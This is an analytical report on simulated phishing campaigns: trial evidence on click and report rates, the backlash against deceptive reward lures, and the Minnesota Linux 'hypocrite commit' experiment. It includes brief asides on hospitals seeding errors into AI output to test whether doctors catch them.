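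Employees assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, and the others clicked 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the click rates were roughly 6.1 and 5.2 percent. The difference was clearest among people who clicked on at least two emails, with 801 in the training half and 647 in the other.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 percent of those who remembered the page agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and their answers don't show that the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

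The San Diego result favoured training by nearly 2 points, whereas this one went against it by nearly 1 point. The trials involved different companies and training pages, and San Diego's control group may have learned something from a suspicious error page. Neither trial gives employers much reason to expect a large improvement from a training page that most people close.

The same company had much more success with warnings. It randomly chose some employees to see a notice above each simulated phishing email saying the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw no notice clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times in an equally large group that saw a short notice and 1,289 times in another that saw a detailed one. But the company put these notices only on simulated emails, not on real ones that its filter had found doubtful. Some employees may have learned to treat the notice as a sign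 of an exercise, in which case it would work less well against a real attack.

### Training people before the test

Employers can also train everyone first and test them later. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested this approach at an American financial technology firm with 12,511 employees. One group watched video lectures and took a quiz, a second also practised on sample emails, and a control group had no training until after the study. Within the next three months, each person received one fake email.

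| Group | Employees | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training yet | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but the control group had only 462 people because the firm needed most of its staff to complete their annual training on time. The true effect on clicks could plausibly lie anywhere between a reduction of about 2 percentage points and an increase of about 3.5. This range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, such as the small improvement in San Diego.

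A poster from CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment. In the poster, the group with exercises reported 37 percent more often than the untrained group, a statistically significant difference. In the table above, the gap is about 11 percent and could easily be due to chance. If both describe the same experiment, the benefit for reporting depends on the method of analysis, so an employer shouldn't rely on it.

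The difficulty of the email had a clearer effect. Rozema and Davis rated each email on the Phish Scale of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which combines the number of visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes and odd addresses, with how well the story fits the recipient's ordinary work. Staff clicked on 7.0 percent of easy emails, 8.7 percent of medium ones and 15.0 percent of hard ones. Training appeared to help somewhat with hard emails and do harm with easy ones, but the comparison at each level uses only part of an already small control group.

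### Programmes in which clicks fell

Some companies have seen much larger improvements. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, followed nearly 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution through three rounds of simulated phishing emails over six months. The click rate fell from 25 to 13 to 7 percent, and the report rate rose from 8 to 13 to 18 percent.

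Everyone received training, however, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The institution varied the timing and wording of the training at a few branches, but these groups had only 76 and 218 members and showed no clear differences.

The emails also changed from round to round. The first round offered holiday gifts, for example, and the third offered a coupon for ice cream. About two-thirds of the emails in the first round addressed people by name and appealed to their interests, compared with about a third in the last. Reweighting the last round to match the first round's mix of emails raises its click rate only from about 7 percent to between 9 and 10 percent, so this change explains little of the fall. But emails of the same type can differ greatly in how hard they are to recognize as phishing. In San Diego, two emails about staff benefits had click rates of 8 and 31 percent.

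The rise in reporting is somewhat harder to explain by the emails becoming easier to spot, because in the last round the email with the most clicks also drew the most reports. Employees may have learned to recognise phishing, discovered the report button, or worked out that a strange offer every three months was probably a test.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied compulsory training, which Lain's trial had not. More than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner received up to ten fake emails each during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action, such as clicking a link or opening an attachment, fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year.

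The result is promising, but again there was no untrained group. The starting figure comes from a single month, and the companies used 31 different emails, with success rates from 0 to 36 percent. The lowest monthly figure, 2.8 percent, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70 percent of people who fell for one email never fell for another. That sounds like learning, but one would expect something similar without any. On average, 5.1 percent of the emails succeeded. Someone who had that chance of failing each time and had five emails still to come would avoid them all with probability:

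*(1 − 0.051)⁵ ≈ 77 percent*

The results for new employees are better evidence that experience helps. New employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. But they may have clicked more because they didn't yet know what the company's real emails looked like, which they would have learned without any phishing tests.

### Why repeat clickers mislead

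Security teams often keep lists of people who click repeatedly, but it is a mistake to conclude that these people have a bad habit or that the training has failed with them in particular. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) show why in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records of 17 campaigns among 19,341 staff at an American university. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20.0 percent clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9.3 percent of those who hadn't clicked.

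A gap like this can appear even if nobody's chance of clicking changes. In an invented example, 800 careful employees each have a 5 percent chance of clicking on any email, and 200 hurried ones have a 25 percent chance. About 40 careful people and 50 hurried ones click on the first email. About 16 percent of these 90 click on the second, compared with about 8 percent of everyone else, because the group that clicked on the first email has a larger share of hurried people.

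Hydari and colleagues tried to separate this sorting from the effect of clicking and then seeing the training page. They estimated the effect at 1.4 percentage points after adjusting for stable differences between people, and at 7.1 points after also correcting for the way each person's earlier clicks and reports influence what happens next. They treat these figures as the lower and upper limits. Both are positive, which means that clicking and then seeing the page made people more likely to click next time.

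They conclude that most repeat clicking is due to differences between employees. This is true if the effect is near its lower limit, but an effect at the upper limit would explain about two-thirds of the gap between 9.3 and 20.0 percent. Since everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, their method also can't show whether the page caused the harm or failed to undo it.

The design of the page may matter. With a basic page, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6 percentage points. With a page that explained which emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and urged people to report such emails, the increase was close to zero. But the university didn't assign these designs at random, and it used the emotional explanation only after emails that appealed to curiosity, which people may learn from more easily whatever the page says.

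A list of repeat clickers is still useful for finding people who need better technical protection. Some of them may have jobs that make phishing harder to avoid. In Lain's trial, the employees who clicked most used computers daily but mainly for one specialised program, such as shop and branch staff.

### Staff as an alarm system

A small reduction in the click rate does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

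*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

In an attack on 20 people, San Diego's click rates of 14 and 12 percent mean that the chances of at least one click are 95 and 92 percent. Targeting more people also makes a report more likely, and one prompt report may allow the security team to protect everyone else. If each of the 20 people has a 10 percent chance of reporting the email, the chance of at least one report is 88 percent.

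Lain and colleagues tested whether a company can rely on its employees to report phishing. The company they studied added a report button to its email program for the participants and about 6,300 other employees. About 10 percent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. From these results, they estimate that if attackers sent a phishing email to 100 people, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one within 5 minutes. This is a projection, because the company sent its test emails to different people at different times and so did not measure the response to a mass attack.

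Employees also kept reporting simulated emails at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. Those who mainly used one specialised program were the most likely to click and the least likely to report. They reported only 7.6 percent of the simulated emails they received, while office workers who used computers for many purposes reported 22 percent.

The trial's 68 percent accuracy figure for employee reports appears to count every report of a simulated email as correct. Of the 7,191 other emails employees reported, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and fewer than one in five were real threats. The false alarms made little work for the company because software sorted the reports first and passed on only about 1.5 a day to a person.

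In the last five months, employees used the system to report 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and traced 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

It is less clear whether simulated phishing makes people report real attacks more often. Apart from the test emails, the participants reported about 3,400 emails, or 0.23 per person. The 6,300 employees outside the experiment reported 4,075, or about 0.65 per person. The tests may have made participants less willing to report, but the gap could also come from differences in the two groups' jobs or from a few enthusiasts who sent in many reports. To find out, a company would have to give everyone the reporting button, send simulated emails to a random half, and compare how many real attacks each half reported.

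Feedback may encourage people to report malicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that people who received confirmation after correctly reporting a malicious email went on to report more. However, they counted people as having received this feedback only if they had correctly reported at least one such email, so the comparison slightly favours good reporters. CREST's *phishing your staff* warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting incidents, so punishing people who click could reduce reporting.

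An early report is most valuable if it comes before the first click. Rozema and Davis compared the timing for the 17 test emails that drew both clicks and reports. The first report came before the first click for 9 of them (53 percent), typically by about half an hour. A security team that takes an hour to read its reports would lose that advantage. Training made no clear difference either. The report came first for 75 percent of the emails in the group with lectures and 29 percent in the group with lectures and exercises, but with so few emails this difference could easily be due to chance.

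### What the scores can measure

Simulated phishing can show how staff behave even when, as in the San Diego campaigns, it teaches them little. More than half of the staff there clicked a link in at least one simulated phishing email within eight months, but after the first email the hospital would have known of only about 10 percent.

For such measurements, the choice of lure matters most. The same San Diego workforce could have had a click rate of 2 percent or 31 percent, depending on the email. Rozema and Davis point out that a company with a target of around 2 percent can meet it by sending emails that are easy to spot, which wouldn't make it any safer. To compare one year with the next, a company could divide the same set of emails at random among its staff each year. It could also replace any email that people had begun to recognise with one of similar difficulty.

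Companies should also say whom they counted. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that phishing studies publish a diagram showing how many people were assigned to each group, followed up and analysed. Readers could then see whether half of a department had left or been excluded afterwards.

Measurement requires much less deception than training does. A company that teaches by embedded training has to keep sending fake emails to everyone. It can estimate a click rate of about 10 percent to within 3 points by emailing about 400 randomly chosen employees, even if it employs 20,000. Comparing departments or measuring rare events would require a larger sample, but not the whole company every month.

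These trials provide little evidence on how much a warning would change the scores, because all of them tested people without notice. Yeng (2026) came closer to testing this by priming some hospital staff before a simulation. Those staff seemed to click less, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the priming had worked. Staff in a standing programme also always have some warning. Tóth and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the tests may have made their participants more cautious, so click rates in such programmes may be lower than in a real attack.

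A hospital that plants wrong answers in its AI system would also have to account for how hard they are to spot. If doctors catch 95 percent of the planted errors, the errors may have been obvious. The hospital could have specialists rate the errors' difficulty beforehand and then assign easy and hard ones to doctors at random. It should also record how soon the first doctor reports each error, because a faulty AI system may give the same wrong advice on every ward, and one early report could protect patients on all of them.

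## Phishing tests that angered employees

The most successful lure in the San Diego trial was a message about a change to the holiday policy. Several employers have gone further and offered staff a reward that didn't exist, and most of them later apologised.

### An extra day off in Newfoundland

Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services, which runs public health care in the Canadian province, switched to a new digital records system called CorCare on 25 April 2026. Yvette Coffey, the head of the nurses' union, said her members had to work compulsory overtime during the launch while managers refused them leave.

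On 16 June, thousands of nurses, doctors and other workers received a simulated phishing email titled "June Holiday". It thanked them for their work on CorCare and offered everyone an extra paid day off, with a link to register. *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* (Barry, 2026) reports that the email came from an outside domain, so a careful reader could have spotted the test. Anyone who clicked the link got a "fail", according to SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026).

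Some employees doubted the offer and, as security teams want people to do, checked it with someone they trusted, in this case their union. *'Nothing short of cruel'* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) describes how NAPE, which represents many of the province's public employees, learned of the email this way late that day. Its president, Jerry Earle, said he then had to explain the situation to the health authority's interim chief executive, Ron Johnson (quoted in Strickland, *Unions Want Accountability After Phishing Test by NLHS*, 2026). If the organisers had made someone at each union a trusted agent, members could have had an answer at once, and the unions would very probably have objected to the lure before anyone sent it.

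One employee who clicked wrote to a union that the email had brought tears, because someone finally seemed to have recognised the staff's hard work. "Instead, I was left feeling foolish," the employee wrote. Sherry Hillier, who leads a third union in the province, complained in CUPE's *Health care workers deserve respect, not scam emails* that the employer knew how desperate people were for time off and used it against them. Earle said that at least one health-care specialist had decided to leave because of the email and that others were talking about retiring. Union leaders have an incentive to stress the damage, and these employees had many other grievances that spring, so it is hard to say how many departures the test caused.

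NL Health Services (2026) apologised the next day, called the approach "not appropriate" and promised to review how it develops such exercises. Johnson said the email would never have gone out if the proper checks had been in place, according to VOCM's *NL Health Services Apologizes* (2026). He didn't yet know whether his own staff had written it or a contractor at Ernst & Young, which helps run the authority's security campaigns. Coffey wanted the authority to give everyone the day off. That would have been out of proportion to one email, because the authority would have lost thousands of working days when it was already short of staff.

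The authority promised to finish its investigation within two weeks. More than two months later, it still wasn't ready to share the details, according to *NLHS Still Reviewing Controversial Holiday Phishing Exercise* (Fagan, 2026). Johnson defended the exercise's "good intentions" but said he had learned from the reaction that the organisation was under pressure, and that he was working with the unions on its culture.

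The authority had good reason to worry about phishing. In 2021 a criminal group used a stolen password to get into the province's health systems, took patients' information and disabled some systems for months.

### Rings, bonuses and an Ebola case

In October 2026, employees of the New York Knicks basketball team received an email that began "Congratulations, your Employee Championship Ring is here". Anyone who clicked had to attend security training, according to Slashdot's *Knicks Sent Employees Fake Offer of Championship Rings In Phishing Test* (2026). The team had celebrated its championship three days before ABC News published *Knicks ownership says it used employee championship rings email as phishing bait* (2026). The owner, Madison Square Garden, had recently been hacked. It stood by its decision to test employees but apologised to them and to fans for using the ring, WFTV's *Knicks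 championship ring email used as part of simulated phishing attack* (2026) reported.

Oregon Health and Science University (OHSU) had made a similar mistake in April 2022, when it sent staff a phishing test offering up to $7,500 for financial hardship during the pandemic. *OHSU falsely promises $7,500 to workers in phishing exercise* (Ehrlich, 2022) quotes a nurse who called the email "tone-deaf". OHSU apologised and deleted the message from people's inboxes.

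| Employer | Lure | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy, a web-hosting company (2020) | A $650 holiday bonus | December of the first pandemic year |
| West Midlands Trains, a British rail operator (2021) | A bonus for work during the pandemic | Staff had kept the trains running |
| OHSU (2022) | Up to $7,500 in hardship aid | Two years of extra work and deaths from COVID |
| UC Santa Cruz (2024) | A notice that someone on campus had Ebola | The university also sends real health warnings |
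| NL Health Services (2026) | An extra paid day off | Compulsory overtime and refused leave |
| New York Knicks (2026) | A free championship ring | The team had just won the title |

In five of these cases, the email offered something the employer could easily have given, and many employees felt they had earned it. To believe the email, they mostly had to believe that their employer was grateful. In the debrief, they learned that they had failed a test and that nobody had meant the thanks. A fake parcel notice doesn't cause the same disappointment, because the recipient hadn't ordered the parcel.

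The Ebola notice frightened people rather than offering them a reward. It also gave them a reason to doubt the university's next health warning, much as Hawaii's drill recording could have led officers to ignore the words "this is not a drill". The fake rewards have a milder version of this problem, since a nurse in Newfoundland may well delete a genuine thank-you that her employer sends later.

A hospital that tests its staff with planted AI errors could upset them in the same way. If it wants to know whether nurses double-check an AI scheduling assistant, it could plant a false message that the assistant has approved someone's leave. That would be a realistic error, but a wrong room number would test the same habit without disrupting anyone's holiday plans.

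### "Real attackers do this too"

Employers usually defend these lures by pointing out that criminals use them. West Midlands Trains said it had chosen the sort of language real criminals use. OHSU had a stronger case, because it had copied the wording of a real phishing email that thousands of its staff had received. An outsider could have written the Newfoundland email too, since the troubles with CorCare were in the news.

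The defence is correct that staff need to be suspicious of surprise bonuses, and an employer that never tests this won't know how many people would fall for one. But an employer can teach that suspicion without sending a fake bonus email. OHSU could have shown everyone the real scam and explained how to recognise it. It could also have promised to announce payments only on its internal website, which would have helped people reject every fake bonus, including ones they had never seen.

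Showing people a scam doesn't measure whether they would fall for it, but testing them with duller lures can. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three different simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company, and the most successful was about renewing the access rights on an employee's badge. A company can therefore set a hard test without promising a fake gift. It wouldn't learn the click rate for fake bonuses in particular, but the remedy would be much the same whatever that rate was.

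The defence would also justify pretending that an employee's relative has had an accident, since criminals sometimes do that, but hardly anyone thinks an employer should test its staff that way. Employees expect criminals to exploit them, but they have a continuing relationship with their employer and need to believe what it tells them. OHSU more or less conceded this in its statement, which called the real scam insensitive and exploitative and admitted that the attempt to educate people "felt the same way".

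### Stress after clicking

Cases in the newspapers are a poor guide to phishing tests in general, because newspapers don't cover the thousands of tests that only briefly annoy people. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) examines a more ordinary campaign. In January 2023, a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees sent each of them one of three simulated phishing emails, unannounced, over three days. Two of the emails appeared to come from the company and one from Microsoft Support. About 27 percent of employees clicked and 18 percent reported the email. Both groups immediately saw an invitation to a questionnaire, which 408 people completed.

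| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now, from 1 to 10 | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day, from 1 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Change in stress since before the email (0 means none) | +0.25 | −0.23 |
| Confidence in dealing with phishing, from 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 4.10 |

People who clicked were more stressed than people who reported the email, by about two points out of ten. Schöps and colleagues conclude that the campaign increased the stress of those who clicked, which is probably true, but the increase looks small. Those who clicked were about as stressed as on an average working day, while those who reported the email were 1.4 points below their average. When people estimated the change themselves, the clickers' increase was about as large as the reporters' decrease. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the reporters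 feeling pleased or relieved that they had caught the email. Eight of the 21 employees interviewed said they had been happy after reporting it.

A few people reacted badly to the phishing test, which may not show in the averages. One person who clicked wrote of feeling "worthless within the company". An IT worker with access to important systems feared being the starting point of a ransomware attack, and another employee was angry that the email had arrived on the first day back after the Christmas holidays.

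The difference in confidence, or *self-efficacy* (people's belief that they can do a particular task), is harder to interpret because Schöps and colleagues couldn't measure it before the campaign. People who clicked may have been less confident to begin with. In answers to open questions, though, 18 people who had clicked described a loss of confidence. One had been sure of recognising phishing emails until clicking on this one. Such people have learned that they can be fooled, and two interviewees thought that humbling people was one of the campaign's benefits. But Schöps and colleagues cite research in which people with low self-efficacy are less likely to protect themselves against phishing, so the loss of confidence could still do harm.

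Most respondents still approved of the campaign. Of the 268 who gave usable answers to the open questions, 84 percent called it effective and 7.5 percent ineffective. Even among those who had clicked, 82 percent thought it was effective. All 21 interviewees were positive, and more than half wanted the emails more often.

These figures probably overstate the support. Only 5.4 percent of those who clicked or reported filled in the questionnaire, and someone who has just fallen for a fake email may not want to follow another link from the same people. More than half of all employees neither clicked nor reported, so they never received an invitation. The respondents also may not have been able to judge whether the campaign worked. Most of them credited it with raising awareness, but they had no way of knowing whether they would click less next time.

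Eight interviewees thought that employees shouldn't talk about the campaign while it was running, because a warning would spoil it for others. This should worry security teams more than the stress scores, because in a real attack a colleague's warning may be the fastest protection. If employees keep quiet because they assume that an odd email is a test, the tests have made the company less safe in a way that click rates don't measure.

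### Why many employees don't mind

At the Swiss company, Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had entered login details on at least two of the three fake websites. Most were positive about the tests. Several were glad to have made the mistake in a test rather than in a real attack, and many valued the regular reminder to be careful. A minority disliked the tests, and some objected to the extra work that compulsory training would bring.

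The company had been sending simulated phishing emails for years, which probably helped employees accept them. Lain and colleagues contrast their interviews with earlier studies in which employees disliked the introduction of such tests and relations with management suffered. People may get used to the emails, or those who hate them may keep quiet or leave. The interviewees had also volunteered, out of about 200 people invited, and may have been polite about their employer's policy even though the researchers promised them confidentiality.

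After the experiment, the company emailed all participants an explanation and gave them 60 days to withdraw their data. Only 14 of 4,554 (0.3 percent) did. This suggests that few were outraged, but many people don't read such emails, and withdrawing wouldn't have stopped the tests.

People can also accept the tests without understanding what is happening. Some interviewees mistook a test for a real attack and thought the training page was a protective feature that had stopped it. Others had become too relaxed. One, who had failed two of the three tests, was confident of never having received a real phishing email at work, and another had opened two emails despite being certain they were bad.

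### What punishment adds

The most direct evidence on punishment comes from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. It started with the claim that phishing tests undermine trust and, when they lead to blame, make people less likely to report incidents. It noted that parts of this claim had never been tested directly. CREST surveyed people who manage security awareness programmes and ran a laboratory experiment.

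In the survey, more than 90 percent of organisations used sanctions for security mistakes, including mistakes other than clicking on test emails. In CREST's published breakdown, 63 percent informed the employee's manager, 42 percent had used disciplinary measures, 32 percent reduced people's access to systems and 15 percent named and shamed them.

The experiment compared three consequences for participants who fell for a phishing email while working on a task: a brief training message, a mandatory course, and a cut in their performance pay. All three made participants less likely to fall for phishing than a control group.

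| Consequence of clicking | Seen as less fair | More anxiety | More mental effort | Worse work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief message | No | No | No | No |
| Compulsory course | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three groups faced the same kind of deception, so the differences between them come from the consequences. The compulsory course did at least as much harm as the fine, although an employer would probably see it as help. The Knicks' employees got both the false gift and the course.

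CREST measured fairness, anxiety, workload and performance, but not trust in an employer or willingness to report a mistake. Its volunteers could lose a little money in the laboratory, but their careers and relationships with managers weren't at stake. The experiment makes it more plausible that punishment damages trust and reporting, but doesn't show that it does.

Punishment appeals to employers partly because mild forms seem to work. At the Swiss company, a warning email copied to the employee's manager prevented repeat failures about as well as a training page did. The brief message in CREST's experiment also worked, without the side effects, so an employer has little to gain from involving the manager.

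### Separating surprise, lure and punishment

Surprise alone doesn't seem to cause much anger. The manufacturing company didn't announce its campaign and the Swiss one gave no dates, but at both companies most of the employees who spoke to researchers approved. CREST advises employers not to run tests in secret, because people who discover them feel watched and start to see the security team as an enemy. Employers can follow this advice by telling staff about a standing programme, without announcing each email.

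The lure probably explains most of the public anger. The unions in Newfoundland accepted that staff needed to learn about cybersecurity but objected to the promise of a day off. Madison Square Garden drew the same distinction in its apology. The evidence is only a comparison between notorious cases and quiet ones, which also differ in their timing and in how well staff and management got on beforehand. The studies of ordinary campaigns can't show whether the lure caused the anger, because the companies didn't use fake rewards.

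A company could test whether a fake bonus damages trust more than other lures do. It could send the bonus email to half its staff and send the other half an email about a badge that was just as hard to recognize as phishing, then compare how much the two groups trusted the company. But this would insult several hundred people to confirm a predictable result. It would be kinder to show a small panel of employees a list of possible lures and ask which ones would make them angry. A panel that included one overworked nurse would probably have stopped the Newfoundland email.

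Nobody has shown how much these tests harm trust over time. Schöps and colleagues measured stress within minutes of the email, and the Swiss interviews took place only once. To find out, an employer could have an outside body survey a random sample of staff before a programme starts and again a year later, asking whether they would tell the security team if they had clicked on something dangerous. The employer could also count how often staff actually report such clicks. Employees who admit to a real mistake within five minutes are extremely useful to a security team, and they are also the people blame is most likely to deter.

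### An email that says it is a test

Some security professionals would drop the deception altogether. In 2024 Matt Linton, who works on security at Google, argued on the company's security blog that companies should replace phishing tests with "phishing fire drills". Google itself has to run a phishing test every year under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

Linton sees no evidence that phishing tests reduce successful attacks, and cites Lain's earlier trial, in which training backfired. He also objects that FedRAMP requires companies to let the fake emails past their filters, which exaggerates the danger and may leave a gap for real attackers if someone forgets to close it. He says the tests lead staff to send the security team thousands of needless reports. Staff also feel tricked, so they trust the team less when it needs them to act quickly.

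His alternative is an email that opens with "Hello! I am a Phishing Email" and says it is a drill. It explains what a real attacker might ask for and how to report the email. The security team then records how many people report it, how soon the first report arrives, and how many reports arrive within 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours.

The complaint about workload is weaker than the others. A drill that asks every employee to send a report will produce more reports than a test that most people ignore. Software can sort the reports in either case, as it did for a deceptive test in Lain's earlier trial.

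The trials support the complaint that phishing tests teach people little, but that is not a reason to stop using them for measurement. Lain and colleagues also suggest labelled drills, because they think most of the benefit of simulated phishing comes from reminding people. A labelled email would remind everyone, not just those who click and reach a training page. It is unknown whether this would work as well. In their study, the reminder came just after an embarrassing mistake, which may be why people remembered it.

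### How far the fire-drill comparison goes

Linton supports his proposal with the history of fire drills. He writes that in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, organisers sometimes held surprise fire tests as though the fire were real, and that these were more likely to injure people than to improve their chances of survival. Deaths fell once buildings had wider doors, lighted exit signs and eventually sprinklers, and announced training replaced surprise tests. Linton gives no figures for the injuries, but his main point doesn't depend on them. He argues that it is better to make mistakes harmless than to demand that nobody makes them. Google, for example, uses passkeys, which replace passwords and can't be stolen by a fake login page. Linton says the company has hardly had to worry about password phishing for nearly a decade.

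The comparison works less well as an argument against all surprise, because an ordinary fire drill can surprise people without deceiving them. Linton's real objection is to deception, and his labelled email would avoid that even if it arrived on an unannounced day.

Fires and phishing also differ in how people find out about them. A fire drill can reasonably start with the bell, since that is how people often learn of a real fire. Readers have to notice a phishing email without any warning, so a test email labeled as a test can't show whether they would.

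A labelled drill can show whether people can find the report button, whether the button works on their phones, and whether reports reach someone who can act on them. It can't measure how many people would click on a convincing lure, or how many would recognise it and report it without being asked. It will also underestimate how long people take to report, because someone who has been told to report an email doesn't first have to decide whether it is genuine.

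A company can learn more from both kinds of test together than from either alone. Suppose 70 percent of its employees report a labelled email within a day (an invented figure) and 18 percent report an unlabelled one, as at the manufacturing company. About 30 percent were away, ignored the request or couldn't work out how to report, and the company can investigate those problems without deceiving anyone. Another 52 percent know how to report but didn't recognise the unlabelled email or didn't bother. Only a deceptive test can reveal this second group, but a small random sample, a dull lure and no penalties would be enough.

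The same division would suit a hospital that relies on AI. It could show every doctor a diagnosis clearly marked as wrong and ask them to report it, which would show whether the reports reach the supplier and how long that takes. Because doctors would practise reporting on the marked errors, the hospital would need far fewer hidden ones.

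## Flawed patches sent to Linux maintainers without consent

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux to see whether anyone would notice. An employer can at least tell its staff that it sends phishing tests, but these developers didn't work for the researchers and had no reason to expect a test.

Anyone can propose changes to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by emailing small pieces of code called *patches*. Experienced developers called maintainers decide which to accept. The researchers used *seeded errors*, deliberate mistakes placed in real work to see whether a reviewer catches them. A hospital would be doing the same if it planted wrong answers in its AI system to see whether its doctors noticed.

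### The study and its late ethics review

Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, and Qiushi Wu, a graduate student, wanted to show that someone malicious could get a flawed patch past the maintainers. They sent the patches from two anonymous Gmail accounts. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches in the study, one of which was in fact correct. None of the three flawed patches entered the Linux code.

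The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the resulting paper, which reviewers scored in the top 5 percent of submissions. IEEE S&P (2021) later acknowledged that one reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem but nobody took it up. In November 2020 Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter, and other security specialists began to object. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others warned in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that open-source developers might stop trusting researchers in general.

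Only then did Wu and Lu consult their university's institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people. The experiment was already over when the board decided the study wasn't research on human subjects and so didn't need its approval. The conference kept the paper. When the conference's committee examined the documents the following spring, it found that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment. It also said researchers should always get a board's decision before they start.

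### The researchers' defence

In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) argued that they had studied a process rather than individuals and had collected no personal data. They said they had pointed out each flaw before anyone could adopt the patch, and had then supplied a correct version. They said they had kept the patches very short to save the maintainers' time, but admitted that they had still wasted some of it, and apologised.

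In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers said they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have looked out for the flawed patches. That is true, but it only justifies not warning the people who would review the patches. Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior developers to act as trusted agents, with the power to block a flawed patch. In the letter withdrawing their paper, Wu and Lu (2021) accepted that they should have obtained community leaders' approval first.

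The researchers' distinction between studying a process and studying individuals is weak, because the process consists of individuals reading patches. One maintainer spent time trying to mentor the invented contributor, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

Other readers there argued about how serious the offence was. One said that his employer regularly sent him fake phishing emails, which he found annoying but hardly comparable to drugging people without their consent. Another replied that someone senior approves an employer's phishing tests and that staff have usually accepted terms of use that allow them. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the letter to the conference, counted wasted time as a harm and said researchers can't judge the ethics of their own experiments. The harm to each maintainer was small, but no independent reviewer had assessed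 it beforehand.

### Hundreds of honest patches under suspicion

In April 2021 Lu's group sent the maintainers five patches from a different project. The patches were poor but sent in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable versions, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. Developers began to remove 190 of the university's earlier patches until they could be rechecked. The university suspended the research on 21 April. The researchers apologised three days later and withdrew the paper on 26 April.

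The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior developers, organised a review of everything the university had contributed. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reported that the review took more than 80 developers. The board published its findings on 5 May, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* lists the results for 435 patches.

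| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of repair | 39 |
| Already repaired by a later patch | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The developers re-examined 145 patches for every flawed one in the experiment. As far as anyone has found, the university's other patches were all honest attempts to fix bugs. On 29 April, Kroah-Hartman still wrote that people had sent patches from university addresses in "bad faith", although the experiment had used Gmail accounts. Another developer, Pavel Machek, asked whether the Linux community owed the university an apology too. Cook (2021), a member of the advisory board, conceded that the wording could have been clearer but defended the review as a necessary precaution.

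The precaution was reasonable, because the developers couldn't tell which patches to trust. The researchers had kept the flawed ones secret to protect the identities of the maintainers who had replied to them. The board advised the university to have an experienced developer check its patches before it sent them, and to scrutinise proposed research more carefully. Cook warned that the university's patches would get "a chilly reception" until it did.

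Planting errors in AI-assisted work could cause the same trouble. It makes extra work for reviewers, who may doubt everything else from the same source once they learn about the test. Doctors who discover that some of last month's AI advice was deliberately wrong will want to know which advice it was, and may start rechecking patients they treated correctly. The hospital can prevent most of this by logging every planted error, correcting each one before it affects a patient, and giving the doctors the full list at the debrief.

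### What three patches could measure

The experiment revealed little about how well maintainers review code. Wu and Lu's account implies that maintainers had approved the flawed patches before learning about the flaws, but IEEE S&P found that maintainers had rejected them for various reasons, not necessarily because of the flaws. It called the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and said the experiments didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims.

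Even a clear result from three patches would have meant little. If maintainers catch half of all such flaws, the chance that they catch three out of three is:

*0.5³ = 12.5 percent*

The chance that they miss all three is the same. A study could therefore make average reviewers look perfect or hopeless by luck.

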